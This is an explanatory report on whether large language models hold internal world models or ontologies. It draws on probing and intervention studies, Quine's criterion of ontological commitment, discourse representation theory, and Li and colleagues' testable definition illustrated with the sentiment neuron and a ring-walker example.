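# Whether language models have an internal ontology or world model, and what evidence would show one

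## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on an enormous body of writing, it can answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. Researchers disagree about what it learns from that training. Some think it learns a world model, an internal record of the things a text describes, their properties and the relations between them. Others think it learns only regularities about which words go together, but so many of them that its output looks as if it came from a world model.

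A language model can be given a short story: *The apple is in Box 1. The book is in Box 5. Anna moves the apple to Box 3.* If the next words are "The apple is in Box", a present-day model continues with "3". Several mechanisms would produce that answer. One is a rule that names the last box mentioned. That rule fails if the next sentence moves the book to Box 2, but a rule that names the last box to share a sentence with the apple still works. This second rule fails if Anna then tips everything in Box 3 into Box 7, because that sentence doesn't mention the apple. A rule that handles this case has to connect the apple to Box 3 and then follow what happens to Box 3, and it is hard to say how such a rule differs from a record of where things are. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) thinks it plausible that no hard line separates a very good model of relations between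 words from a simulator of the situation they describe.

Correct answers alone do not show which mechanism produced them. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the extreme case of a program that could predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. They say it would be unhelpful to describe this program as having a model of the game. The mechanism matters because it determines how a system handles inputs unlike those already tried.

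### How a language model arrives at "3"

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model is trained on next-token prediction, in which it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix how it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, and the procedure repeats over billions of steps. Chatbots usually get further training, some of it based on human rankings of their answers, but they still write one token at a time.

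The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the lists of earlier tokens. The numbers computed for the word "it" can therefore depend on the noun that "it" stands for. These lists are called the model's activations. The last layer's list for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

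The parameters stay fixed after training, and the training text contained nothing about where Anna put this particular apple. If anything inside the model represents the fact that the apple is now in Box 3, it must be in the activations. Most research on internal world models consists of ways to examine those activations.

Static word embeddings, an older technique, are a useful baseline for comparison with language models. A static embedding is one fixed list of numbers per word, computed from which words occur near it. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, among them J. R. Firth, whose slogan was "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In the Word2Vec embeddings of 2013, taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives something close to the list for "queen". But "bank" gets a single list whether it means a riverside or a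 lender, and averaging the lists of a phrase's words gives the same result for "a law book" and "a book law". The list for "apple" is likewise the same before and after Anna moves the apple, so it cannot by itself encode the apple's present location, whereas a language model's activations at the word "apple" can differ from one story to the next.

To find out whether the location is in the activations, researchers use a probe, a simple function trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning that they only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. A researcher would run thousands of box stories through the model, record the activations, train the probe on some of the stories to name the apple's box, and test it on the rest. Researchers keep the probe simple because, as Andreas warns, a powerful one could learn to work out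 the location itself, and its success then wouldn't show that the model had done so.

An intervention changes the activations. Suppose a probe has identified the pattern of numbers that goes with "apple in Box 3". While the model processes the story, the researcher subtracts that pattern and adds the one for Box 4, without changing the text. If the model then continues with "4", although no sentence mentions Box 4, the pattern helped produce the answer.

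### What people mean by a world model

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head, which lets it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its movement follows the height of the tide at a given place. To predict with such a device, a person translates the outside process into positions of the machine, lets the machine run, and translates the result back. This sense of "model" is demanding because the model has to work in the same way as the thing modelled and run ahead of events. Before Anna tipped out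 Box 3, a system with a model of the boxes in Craik's sense could work out where the apple would end up if she did.

Early AI programs had world models because programmers wrote them. SHRDLU, from around 1970, answered questions about blocks on a table using a hand-built description of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, such descriptions failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

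The term came back through reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives its precise meaning in that field: a world model takes the current state of the environment and an action, and computes what is needed to predict the next state. A program with a world model can plan by trying out actions internally. Engineers supply this model or build a separate component to learn it, so, as Li and colleagues remark, it is clear that the model exists and where it is.

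Whether a language model has a world model is an open question because nobody built one into it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, mostly use "world model" in a weaker sense, to mean a representation of the current state of some domain. Li and colleagues argue that this should be the minimum requirement. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network uses camera input to represent the robot's position on a simplified floor plan of the room. The network need not simulate what would happen if the robot turned left. They leave simulation out partly because they want criteria that experimenters can already test. In the box story, a representation linking the apple to Box 3 would be enough, even if the model could compute nothing about further moves.

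These senses differ by degrees, and Andreas arranges them by the questions a model can answer. A printed map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn lies from the Sun than Mercury does, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can be run forward to show those positions and the date of the next eclipse. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because the orbits are built into the gears. That requires a physical simulation of the forces. In the box example, a map shows that the apple is in Box 3, and something like an orrery can follow the story through another move. Only a simulator can work out what happens if the bottom of Box 3 falls out when Anna lifts it. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate text ordinarily, and thought they might rank higher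 when given tools or room to write out intermediate steps.

A map also needs someone to use it. Mitchell asks what uses the map when it is inside a brain or a neural network, and says this is poorly understood. In a language model, only the model's own later computations could use it. If a researcher can decode a map from the activations but no later computation uses it, the map has no effect on the model's output.

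### The dispute

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave the sceptical position its name. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and denied that the resulting text rests on any model of the world. Their main reason was that the training data contain the forms of language but not what people mean by them. In their view, the output seems coherent because human readers cannot help imagining an author with beliefs and intentions. They also cited experiments of the time in which models no longer seemed to understand once testers removed accidental cues from the questions.

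By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network learns a world model by learning to predict text accurately, because text is a projection of the world. Andreas makes the argument more carefully, and Millière and Buckner explain that version with a number series. Someone who has to continue 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better to represent the series as the primes than to memorise it. For a document, the hidden causes are the situation described and the author's beliefs about it, and representing them may be the most compact way to predict the words. Andreas adds an example similar to the boxes. Instructions for mixing coloured liquids never include the step of emptying a beaker that is already empty, so a model that keeps track of the beakers can rule out sentences with that step.

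This argument shows why a world model would help with prediction, but not that training produces one. Training rewards the right token however the model arrives at it, and in most stories about boxes the simple rule about shared sentences would earn nearly all the reward. The sceptics' argument applies mainly to whether a model's states can refer to real apples. It applies much less to whether the model keeps track of what a story has said about an apple, because the sentences supply that information. Saying that the system is merely predicting tokens doesn't strengthen their argument. Millière and Buckner call this reasoning the Redescription Fallacy and compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings.

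*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2022 that autoregressive language models, which generate text by predicting one token after another, lack world models in principle, and that he proposed a different architecture. Because his claim covers all models of this design, not only those of 2022, a single clear case of a world model inside one would refute it, at least for any sense of the term that the case satisfies. A less sweeping doubt is now common. Quanta Magazine describes today's systems as having "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that do not add up to a consistent whole. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) accepts language models as useful models of human language processing, but argues that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine.

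In a 2022 survey, specialists were almost evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in some non-trivial sense. In 2026, Van Duijn and colleagues found the field still deeply divided over understanding.

### Decodable, used, about the world

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims about a piece of information, such as the apple's location. The first is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. The second is that the model uses it, so the output depends on it. The third is that it is about the world and not only about text.

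Decodability is the easiest to establish and proves the least. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) tested it on simple machine-written stories about moving objects. A decoder recovered the state of the story with 98.1% accuracy from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. Accuracy was 98.5% when the decoder received only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the fixed lists of numbers the model starts with before any layer has mixed in context. Unlike a linear probe, this decoder could itself combine information across sentences and apply the rule for updating the story's state, so its high accuracy isn't evidence that Qwen had kept track of anything.

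Static embeddings allow a similar check for facts such as where a city lies or when a person lived. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns the analyses behind four published decoding results with static embeddings in place of the language model's activations, keeping the decoders and scoring the same. Word co-occurrence is enough to explain whatever accuracy the embeddings reach, so only accuracy above that level can be evidence that the language model has added something.

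A probe can also miss information that a model represents. Andreas describes relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, for which models often give the right answer even though a linear approximation of their computation does not. A failed linear probe therefore rules out a linear representation but not other kinds.

Interventions can test whether a model uses a representation. The apple's location might be encoded in the activations only as a by-product, while the answer "3" comes from the simple rule about shared sentences. A probe could not detect this, but changing the encoded location would show whether the answer depends on it. An edit that merely makes the token "4" more likely would also change the answer, so the evidence is stronger if the same edit changes what the model writes about which box is empty, or about what falls out when Anna tips over Box 4.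 Van Duijn and colleagues regard interventions as the strongest evidence for claims of this kind and also the scarcest. They require access to a model's parameters, which has confined most of the work to small models and narrow tasks.

A model could pass all these tests on the box story without representing anything in the world, because the apple does not exist. It is only a discourse entity, an item that a text introduces and can refer back to, and keeping track of it requires nothing outside the text. Paris, by contrast, has a latitude whether or not anyone writes about it, and a representation of that latitude can be wrong. Yet a model trained on text alone has received only sentences about Paris, much like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which is limited to eavesdropping on an undersea cable. A probe may recover the latitude, and an intervention may show that the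 model's answers depend on it. Whether the model's internal state represents the city, or only how people write about the city, depends on what it takes for an internal state to be about something.

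## What it would mean for a machine to have an ontology

An ontology is what a person, theory or system treats as things. A thing such as Paris has several properties, can go by more than one name, and stays the same thing while its population grows. A probe that recovers the latitude of Paris from a model's activations therefore does not show whether the model treats Paris as a thing. Philosophers and computer scientists use the word "ontology" differently, so a language model might have an ontology in one sense and lack it in another.

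### Inventories, commitments and written schemes

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, and an ontology is a proposed inventory of it. One philosopher's inventory might contain only material bodies, and another's might add numbers. Guarino's *Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (1998) describes such an inventory as a system of categories that does not depend on any particular language, so Aristotle's ontology is the same in Greek and in English. An inventory can be wrong, for example if it lists numbers and there are none.

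"Ontology" can also mean the things that a theory requires to exist, whether or not the theory is true. Some nineteenth-century astronomers explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Vulcan was part of their theory's ontology, although there is no such planet.

In computer science, an ontology is something an engineer writes. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) gives the standard definition, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization consists of the objects and concepts assumed to exist in an area of interest and the relations among them. Engineers write ontologies so that separate programs can exchange information and interpret it the same way. In one of Gruber's examples, engineering programs need a shared definition of a physical quantity. A first attempt specifies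 the computer's number format and permits only seven units. Gruber rejects both restrictions because a length of three metres is the same length however a machine stores it. For AI systems, Gruber writes, what exists "is that which can be represented", so an ontology of unicorns is as legitimate as one of lengths.

Guarino makes the idea of a conceptualization more exact by defining a conceptual relation as a function. At the start of the box story, the relation "in" pairs the apple with Box 1 and the book with Box 5. After Anna's first move, it pairs the apple with Box 3 and the book with Box 5. The meaning of "in" stays the same when the list of pairs changes, so the definition has to cover every arrangement. If D is the set of things and W the set of possible arrangements of them, "in" is a function ρ that takes each arrangement w in W to a list ρ(w) of pairs from D. By this standard,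 a machine has the relation "in" only if it can produce the right list for any arrangement.

No human mind meets that standard either. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (Fabry, Barton and Ethier, 2025) reports an objection by the ontology researcher Fabian Neuhaus. A person can know that birches and aspens are different kinds of tree without being able to tell them apart, so their concept of a birch does not sort trees correctly in every possible situation. A language model that sometimes puts the apple in the wrong box might likewise have the relation "in" but apply it badly.

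Guarino also separates a system's ontology from the rest of its knowledge. The ontology contains what is true in every state of affairs, such as that a box can contain things. What he calls the core knowledge base contains facts about a particular state of affairs, such as that the apple is in Box 3. The core knowledge base is close to what this report calls a world model in the weak sense, and the ontology supplies the kinds and relations that the model uses.

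Nobody wrote such a scheme for a language model. But Gruber says that every knowledge-based system is committed to some conceptualization "explicitly or implicitly", and researchers hope to find an implicit commitment in a network. To find one, they need a way to tell what a system is committed to when no one has written it down.

### Quine's criterion

The best-known method for identifying a theory's ontology comes from the philosopher Quine's essay *On What There Is* (1948). Quine begins by asking what someone who says "Pegasus does not exist" is talking about, if there is no Pegasus. An imaginary opponent, McX, concludes that Pegasus must exist as an idea in people's minds. Quine replies that people who deny Pegasus are not denying the idea. Nobody confuses the Parthenon with the idea of it, since only the building is visible.

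Quine borrows Bertrand Russell's solution and rewrites the sentence without the name. Pegasus is the winged horse that Bellerophon captured, so the denial becomes roughly "Nothing is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured". This sentence makes sense without naming Pegasus. Words like "something" and "nothing" take over the role the name seemed to have. Logicians express these words with variables, so "Some dogs are white" becomes "There is an x such that x is a dog and x is white".

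Quine's criterion is that a theory is committed to exactly those entities that its variables must be able to stand for in order for its statements to be true. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but not a further entity, whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, unless someone finds a paraphrase that avoids them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* applies the same distinction to computer ontologies. The formula ∃x unicorn(x), "there is a unicorn", is a strong commitment. The formula ∀x(unicorn(x) → ∃y(horn(y) ∧ part(y, x))), "anything that is a unicorn has a horn as a part", is true even if there are no unicorns, so a system can contain a lot of information about unicorns without being committed to any.

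Applying the criterion means collecting the statements a theory affirms, rewriting them with variables, and working out what the variables must stand for if the statements are to be true. The first step is already difficult with a language model, because its parameters and activations are numbers, not statements it affirms. Its output contains statements, but the same model will write an essay arguing that numbers exist for one user and an essay arguing that they don't for the next.

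A researcher could try to translate the activations into statements instead. Suppose a certain pattern is present whenever the apple is in Box 3. The researcher might translate it as "There is something that is an apple and is in Box 3", which requires an apple and a box. But the pattern fits "The story is in state 17" equally well, which requires only a story and its states. The ontology would then come from the researcher's choice of sentence.

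A better approach is to ask what a variable does. In "Something is an apple, is bruised and is in Box 3", the variable makes all three descriptions apply to the same item. A network would have a counterpart to this if part of its activations stood for the apple, the patterns for "bruised" and "in Box 3" attached to that part, and the same patterns could attach to the book instead. Linking an item to its own attributes in this way is called binding. A network with a separate pattern for every complete situation, with no parts for individual items or attributes, would have no such counterpart, even if it answered every question correctly. Quine's criterion does not apply directly to either network, but experiments can investigate the difference between them.

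### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Behaviour may not be enough to settle the matter even for human speakers. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a temporal slice of one, meaning the rabbit during some short stretch of time. According to *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008), Quine claimed that an interpreter could take the word to apply to any of these with little effect on which sentences come out true. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which interpretation is right, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist cannot find out.

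The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour whole rabbits, because the ear and the foot are different parts. Quine replies that the linguist also has to translate the word for "same", which might mean "belongs to the same animal as". A change in the translation of one word can always make up for a change in another.

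Quine later generalised the argument using proxy functions, which Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, describes as Quine's favourite route to the conclusion. A proxy function f is a one-to-one mapping of the objects under discussion, such as one that takes each object to all the space outside it. We can then reinterpret the words so that "the apple" names f(apple), "Box 3" names f(Box 3), and "in" holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when x is in y. "The apple is in Box 3" is true in the same circumstances as before, although "the apple" now refers to all the space outside the apple. The same method works for every other sentence.

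Two of the best-known replies to Quine are based on how words combine. Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that if "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, speakers should accept "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with a white foot, since one of its parts is white. If they accept it only for white rabbits, a translator who keeps the rabbit-part reading has to give "white" a contrived meaning, such as "part of a white animal", and do the same for many other adjectives. In 1993, Jerry Fodor looked for evidence in how speakers join descriptions with "and". Both arguments make the rival translations look awkward, but Quine's defenders can accept this, since an awkward translation may still fit everything that speakers say.

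Other philosophers deny that linguistic behaviour alone determines reference. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) identifies that claim as the premise in dispute. Without it, other facts, such as a word's causal history or the way the speaker's mind is organised, could determine whether the word refers to rabbits or rabbit parts. Researchers can examine a language model's internal organisation in unusual detail, and can test whether it groups information about the ear and the foot under one item. That would show how the model groups its information, but an activation pattern that appears with rabbits also appears with undetached rabbit parts, so deciding which of them the pattern refers to requires a theory of reference.

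### Words, records and things

Linguists found a way to study how a system groups information, separately from reference, long before language models existed. Karttunen, in *Discourse Referents*, imagined a machine that reads a text and stores its content to answer questions. The machine has to keep a file with a record for each individual mentioned in the text, and add any information about that individual to the record. The hard part is determining when to open a new record. After "Bill has a car", a text can continue "It is black". After "Bill doesn't have a car", it can't, although the words "a car" occur in both sentences. Only the first sentence introduces what Karttunen called a discourse referent, here called a discourse entity.

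Karttunen found the same contrast with unicorns. A sentence about the unicorn's gold mane can follow "Bill saw a unicorn" but not "Bill didn't see a unicorn". Since unicorns don't exist, he concluded that the contrast is a fact about language, not about what exists.

The word "not" is a poor guide to when a record is needed. "John forgot to write a term paper" introduces no paper, although it contains no negation, while "John didn't fail to find an answer" does introduce an answer. A negative sentence with a verb like "realize" can introduce an item too, as the dime in "Bill didn't realize that he had a dime. It was in his pocket." A reader must also track whose account an item belongs to. If Bill says he saw a lion on the street, the text can go on to report his claim that the lion had escaped from the zoo, even if the narrator thinks there was no lion. Karttunen's machine would need separate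 sets of records for the world as the speaker describes it and the world as Bill describes it.

In an abstract for the same work, Karttunen traced these patterns to hidden variables of the kind Quine discussed. A phrase like "a car" contains a variable, and it introduces a discourse entity when the speaker asserts or presupposes the statement that governs the variable. Irene Heim and Hans Kamp independently developed full theories of this process in the early 1980s. Heim adopted the comparison with a file. Zeevat's *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* traces that comparison to historians' card indexes, which had one card per topic and cross-references between cards.

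Kamp's version shows why "It is black" fails after the negative sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) illustrates this with sentences about farmers and donkeys. A hearer of "A farmer chased a donkey" builds the structure [x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]. The letters before the colon are the discourse entities, and the conditions after it record what the hearer has been told about them. On hearing "He caught it", the hearer adds the letters v and w with the condition caught(v, w), then works out that v = x and w = y. "Pedro doesn't have a donkey" produces [x: Pedro(x), ¬[y: donkey(y), owns(x, y)]]. The donkey's letter, y, is inside the inner brackets, under the negation sign. A later "it" belongs to the outer brackets, where y is unavailable, so it cannot refer to the donkey.

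So far the theory covers only the hearer's record. A separate step connects the record to a situation by assigning an individual to each letter, and the record is true of the situation if some assignment satisfies all the conditions. For "Bill has a car", the word "car", the entity in the hearer's record and the vehicle in Bill's drive are therefore three different things. If Bill lies about having a car, there is a word and an entity in the record, but no vehicle. If he says he has no car, there is only the word. A language model could respond to the word without keeping a record, or keep a good record of things that don't exist.

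### Four tests on one text

A short text can show what separates a record of things from a record of words:

*Mara has a green boat called Heron, with a cracked hull. She paints the boat red. Her children call the boat the Tub. Joe, in the next harbour, has a white boat, also called Heron. Joe's son says there is a yellow boat in the shed, but the shed is empty.*

For comparison, imagine a program that lists, for every word, the other words that have shared a sentence with it, most recent first, and answers questions by following these links. It has a record for the word "boat" but none for any actual boat.

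A thing persists through change. Quine says people take an earlier and a later glimpse of something round to be glimpses of one penny because this gives the simplest account of their experience. Similarly, a reader of the first two sentences takes the green boat and the red boat to be one boat with a new colour and the old crack. The word-tracker passes this test. When asked about the boat's colour, it finds the latest colour word linked to "boat", which at that point is "red". It also finds "cracked", so it correctly answers that the red boat has a cracked hull.

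Two names can refer to one thing. Quine uses the logician Gottlob Frege's example that "Evening Star" and "Morning Star" both name the planet Venus, which someone had to discover by observation. After the third sentence, a reader knows that the Tub has a cracked hull. The word-tracker can reach the same answer, because "Tub" leads to "boat" and "boat" leads to "cracked". A harder test is to recognize when one name can't replace the other. If Joe has never heard the children's nickname and someone tells him that the Tub has sunk, he doesn't learn that Mara's boat has sunk.

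In *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*, Saba (2024) tested several models, of which GPT-4 and Llama 3 did best, on a question of this more demanding kind. He asked whether "Madrid" could replace "the capital of Spain" in "Maria thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". All of them approved the replacement, which turns Maria's belief into the belief that Madrid was not always Madrid. Saba concluded that neural networks have no notion of the identity of an object. The result is too weak to support that conclusion, because it concerns only models from spring 2024, and a model could misjudge an abstract question about substitution and still keep track of which names belong to which city.

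One name can also pick out two things. Quine mocked philosophers who believe in merely possible men by asking how many of them are standing in a given empty doorway. He saw no sense in talking about entities unless one can say when they are the same and when they are distinct. The word-tracker cannot tell Joe's boat from the Tub. When asked whether Joe's boat has a cracked hull, it follows "Joe" to "boat" and "boat" to "cracked" and answers yes, although nothing in the text supports that answer. It also now gets the Tub's colour wrong, because the latest colour linked to "boat" is white. Separate lists for "boat" with "Mara" and "boat" with "Joe" would fix this, but they would fail if Mara bought a second boat. A program that handles every such case has to keep one list per boat instead of one per word.

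The models Saba tested also had trouble with a harder case, in which one use of a word refers to several things at once. In the example, someone reading a newspaper throws it away because "they" fired a favourite columnist. Here "newspaper" refers to the physical object thrown away, the content being read, and the editorial board blamed for the firing. When Saba asked for a diagram of the entities and relations, every model showed the physical newspaper firing the columnist.

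Finally, a text can deny that a thing exists. The word-tracker links "boat" to "yellow" and "shed", so it reports a yellow boat in the shed. A rule that looks for "not" wouldn't help, because the sentence contains no "not". A rule that also covered "empty" would work here but fail on other wordings, as Karttunen's examples show. Deleting the yellow boat would also be a mistake, because the text could continue "He claims it has two masts". A competent reader records the boat as part of what Joe's son says, but not as part of what is in the shed.

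The shared-name test is the hardest of these for a model that only tracks words, but a large enough collection of special rules might still produce a correct answer. Researchers can make the tests stricter by intervening on the model's activations. If they change what the activations encode about the colour of Mara's boat, the model's answers about the Tub should change to match, and its answers about Joe's Heron should stay the same. A model that passed would be treating the boats as discourse entities.

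### Asking the chatbot

Asking a chatbot what exists would be simpler, but its answers are limited evidence of its ontology. A chatbot will usually say that there are no unicorns. Its training text contains many sentences to that effect, and its further training has shaped how it answers such questions. The reply is good evidence of what people write about unicorns, but it doesn't show whether the model handles unicorns differently from horses when it processes a story. People's own statements about ontology have a similar limitation. Someone may insist that there are no such things as species and then remark that some species are cross-fertile. By Quine's criterion, the second statement commits them to the existence of species, despite their denial.

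As in the box story, different mechanisms can give the same answer. One program might store a location for each object, and another a list of contents for each box. Gruber (2009) notes in *Ontology (Definition)* that a program can communicate in the terms of an ontology without using those terms to encode its own knowledge. Engineers who want programs to work together can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to know a model's internal ontology.

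Answers also depend on how the user words the request. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree. They repeated the request after telling the model that they were from Iran, and again in Persian. The pictures were strikingly similar, each showing an isolated trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. They present another version of the request, which began by stating that everything in the world is connected, as an example of how different assumptions can change what comes into view. From a wider exercise with four chatbots, they conclude that other ways of conceiving things stay largely hidden even when the training data contain them. A default answer can therefore understate what a model is able to represent. It can also simply reflect convention, since most people leave out the roots when they draw a tree, though they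 know that trees have them.

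## A testable definition of an internal world model

A useful definition of "world model" has to describe something researchers can look for in the activations, because they can't determine what a chatbot represents from its answers alone. Li and colleagues propose a precise definition of this kind for the weak sense of the term, in which a world model is a representation of the current state of some domain. They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner.

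### Two routes to one floor plan

The world, W, is the living room with the robot in it. The camera is the observation function, α, which turns the state of the world into data, X, in this case an image. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations, Z, at some layer. The rest of the network, f₂, turns those activations into the output, Y, which drives the motors. M is a simplified version of the world, here the robot's position on a floor plan.

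There are two routes from the living room to a point on the plan. A person can measure where the robot stands and mark the spot, which amounts to a function φ from W to M. Or a researcher can let the camera take its image, run the first stage of the network, and apply a probe, g, to the activations. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same point:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

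The definition doesn't require a mathematical description of W or α. A living room, for example, is far too complicated to describe that way, but a person with a tape measure can still work out φ.

Without restrictions on φ and g, any network would satisfy this equation. A researcher could choose any g and define φ as the output of the route through the network, so the two routes would agree by definition even if M were meaningless. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from sets of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, these are usually linear functions or, more strictly, readings of a single neuron. For φ, when the world is a real one, they are functions a person can understand, such as a position on a plan or a label that someone could quickly assign.

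### Ruling out trivial cases

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input. If the robot had a sensor that supplied its coordinates, a probe would find them in the activations only because the network had passed them along. Less obviously, word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so a network that receives such counts need not have learned those facts.

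Li and colleagues take another example from a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1980. The state of a swinging pendulum consists of an angle and a speed. Suppose an instrument records only the angle, and a network trained to predict the next reading has activations that track the full state, including the speed. This requires less inference than it may seem to, because two successive angles are enough to estimate the speed, even though no single reading contains it. Takens showed that if a system's state has n dimensions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity normally contains a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. The pendulum's state has two dimensions, so the network may have done no more than store its last five inputs.

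Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function can compute M from the output. If engineers train a network to report the robot's position, the position has to appear somewhere in the network before the output, so finding it there is no surprise. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A model can be learned and emergent and still have no effect on the output, because f₂ may use a different part of the activations. When a layer has thousands of activations, some linear function of them is likely to match some simple fact about the world by chance. A *causal* world model must also help determine the output, a requirement meant to exclude such matches. It is causally complete if M fully determines the output. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete model in ChatGPT, but they think it possible for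 networks trained on small artificial tasks. A partial causal model determines only some aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right. That aspect has to vary, because anything would "predict" an output that never changes.

The last term, *local*, relaxes the definition by requiring the equation to hold only for some states of the world. A language model might keep track of objects in simple stories about boxes but fail to do so in legal contracts. Calling its world model local makes clear that a result about the stories is not a claim about everything the system reads. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

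### The sentiment neuron

Their main example is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. They then used the network's 4,096 units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The classifications were 92.88% accurate using all the units and 92.30% accurate using a single unit, now known as the sentiment neuron.

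In the definition's terms, W contains the reviewers and their feelings, and α is the process of writing a review. X is the text, M is the writer's sentiment, φ is the label that a human reader would give, and g reads one neuron. The model seems to be emergent, because the probabilities for the next character usually reveal little about whether the writer liked the product. It is also causal, because the network wrote positive reviews when Radford and colleagues held the neuron at 1 and negative reviews when they held it at −1, though some of the negative ones still contained praise. The causal model is only partial, because sentiment doesn't determine the next character.

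Whether the model is learned depends on which functions of the input count as simple. If "simple" means reading one number from the input, the neuron passes, because no single character reveals a review's sentiment. The case for the neuron is weaker if weighted counts of short word sequences also qualify, since a classifier of that kind, which Radford and colleagues cite for comparison, reached 91.87% accuracy on the same film reviews.

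In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) questioned the neuron's importance. They trained a sentiment classifier on all the other units, and it was 91.87% accurate on a standard set of sentences, compared with 91.76% when the neuron was included. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one using the neuron alone. So the network holds information about sentiment in many units. But they removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the network, so their result doesn't undermine the earlier finding that intervening on the neuron changed the text the network generated.

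When they also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, the accuracy of a classifier based on the network's final state fell to 52%, close to chance. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as an estimate of local sentiment. The network may therefore represent the tone of the last few words, not the writer's feelings. These usually agree in ordinary reviews, so the equation holds about equally well with either as M.

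### A walker on a ring

To make the conditions easier to check, suppose a walker makes ten moves, each left or right, and a network receives them as ten numbers, +1 for right and −1 for left.

If the walker is on a straight line, its position is the sum of the ten input numbers. A probe may well find this position in the network's activations, but anyone could get it by adding the numbers. The position therefore fails the condition for being learned, even if the network relies on it.

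Now the walker is on a ring of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, so five moves to the right lead back to the start. It starts at cell 0, which has a door, and the network's only output is whether the walker ends at the door. Suppose a linear probe can read the final cell from the activations. No linear function can read it from the input. The order of the moves doesn't affect where the walker ends, so the function must weight every move equally. Its result then depends only on the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. Ten moves to the right give a difference of 10, and five moves each way give a difference of 0, but both walks end at cell 0. A linear function gives the same result for both only if the weight is zero, in which case it gives the same result for every walk.

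The cell therefore counts as learned. It also counts as emergent, because the output is "no" for cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the cell can't be computed from the output alone. To test whether the network uses the cell, a researcher could give it a walk that ends at cell 2, replace the activation pattern for cell 2 with the one for cell 0, and see whether the output changes to "yes". If the output always matches the substituted cell after such edits, the model is causally complete, since the cell alone determines the output.

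A network could learn this task without recording the cell. It could compute the total and output "yes" whenever the total is −10, 0 or 10. Its answers would always be right, but if its activations held only the total and the answer, no linear probe could read the cell from them. In *When do neural networks learn world models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, networks biased towards simple solutions recover the hidden variables behind their data. Their proof is for networks trained on many tasks, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained only to answer one question about a door.

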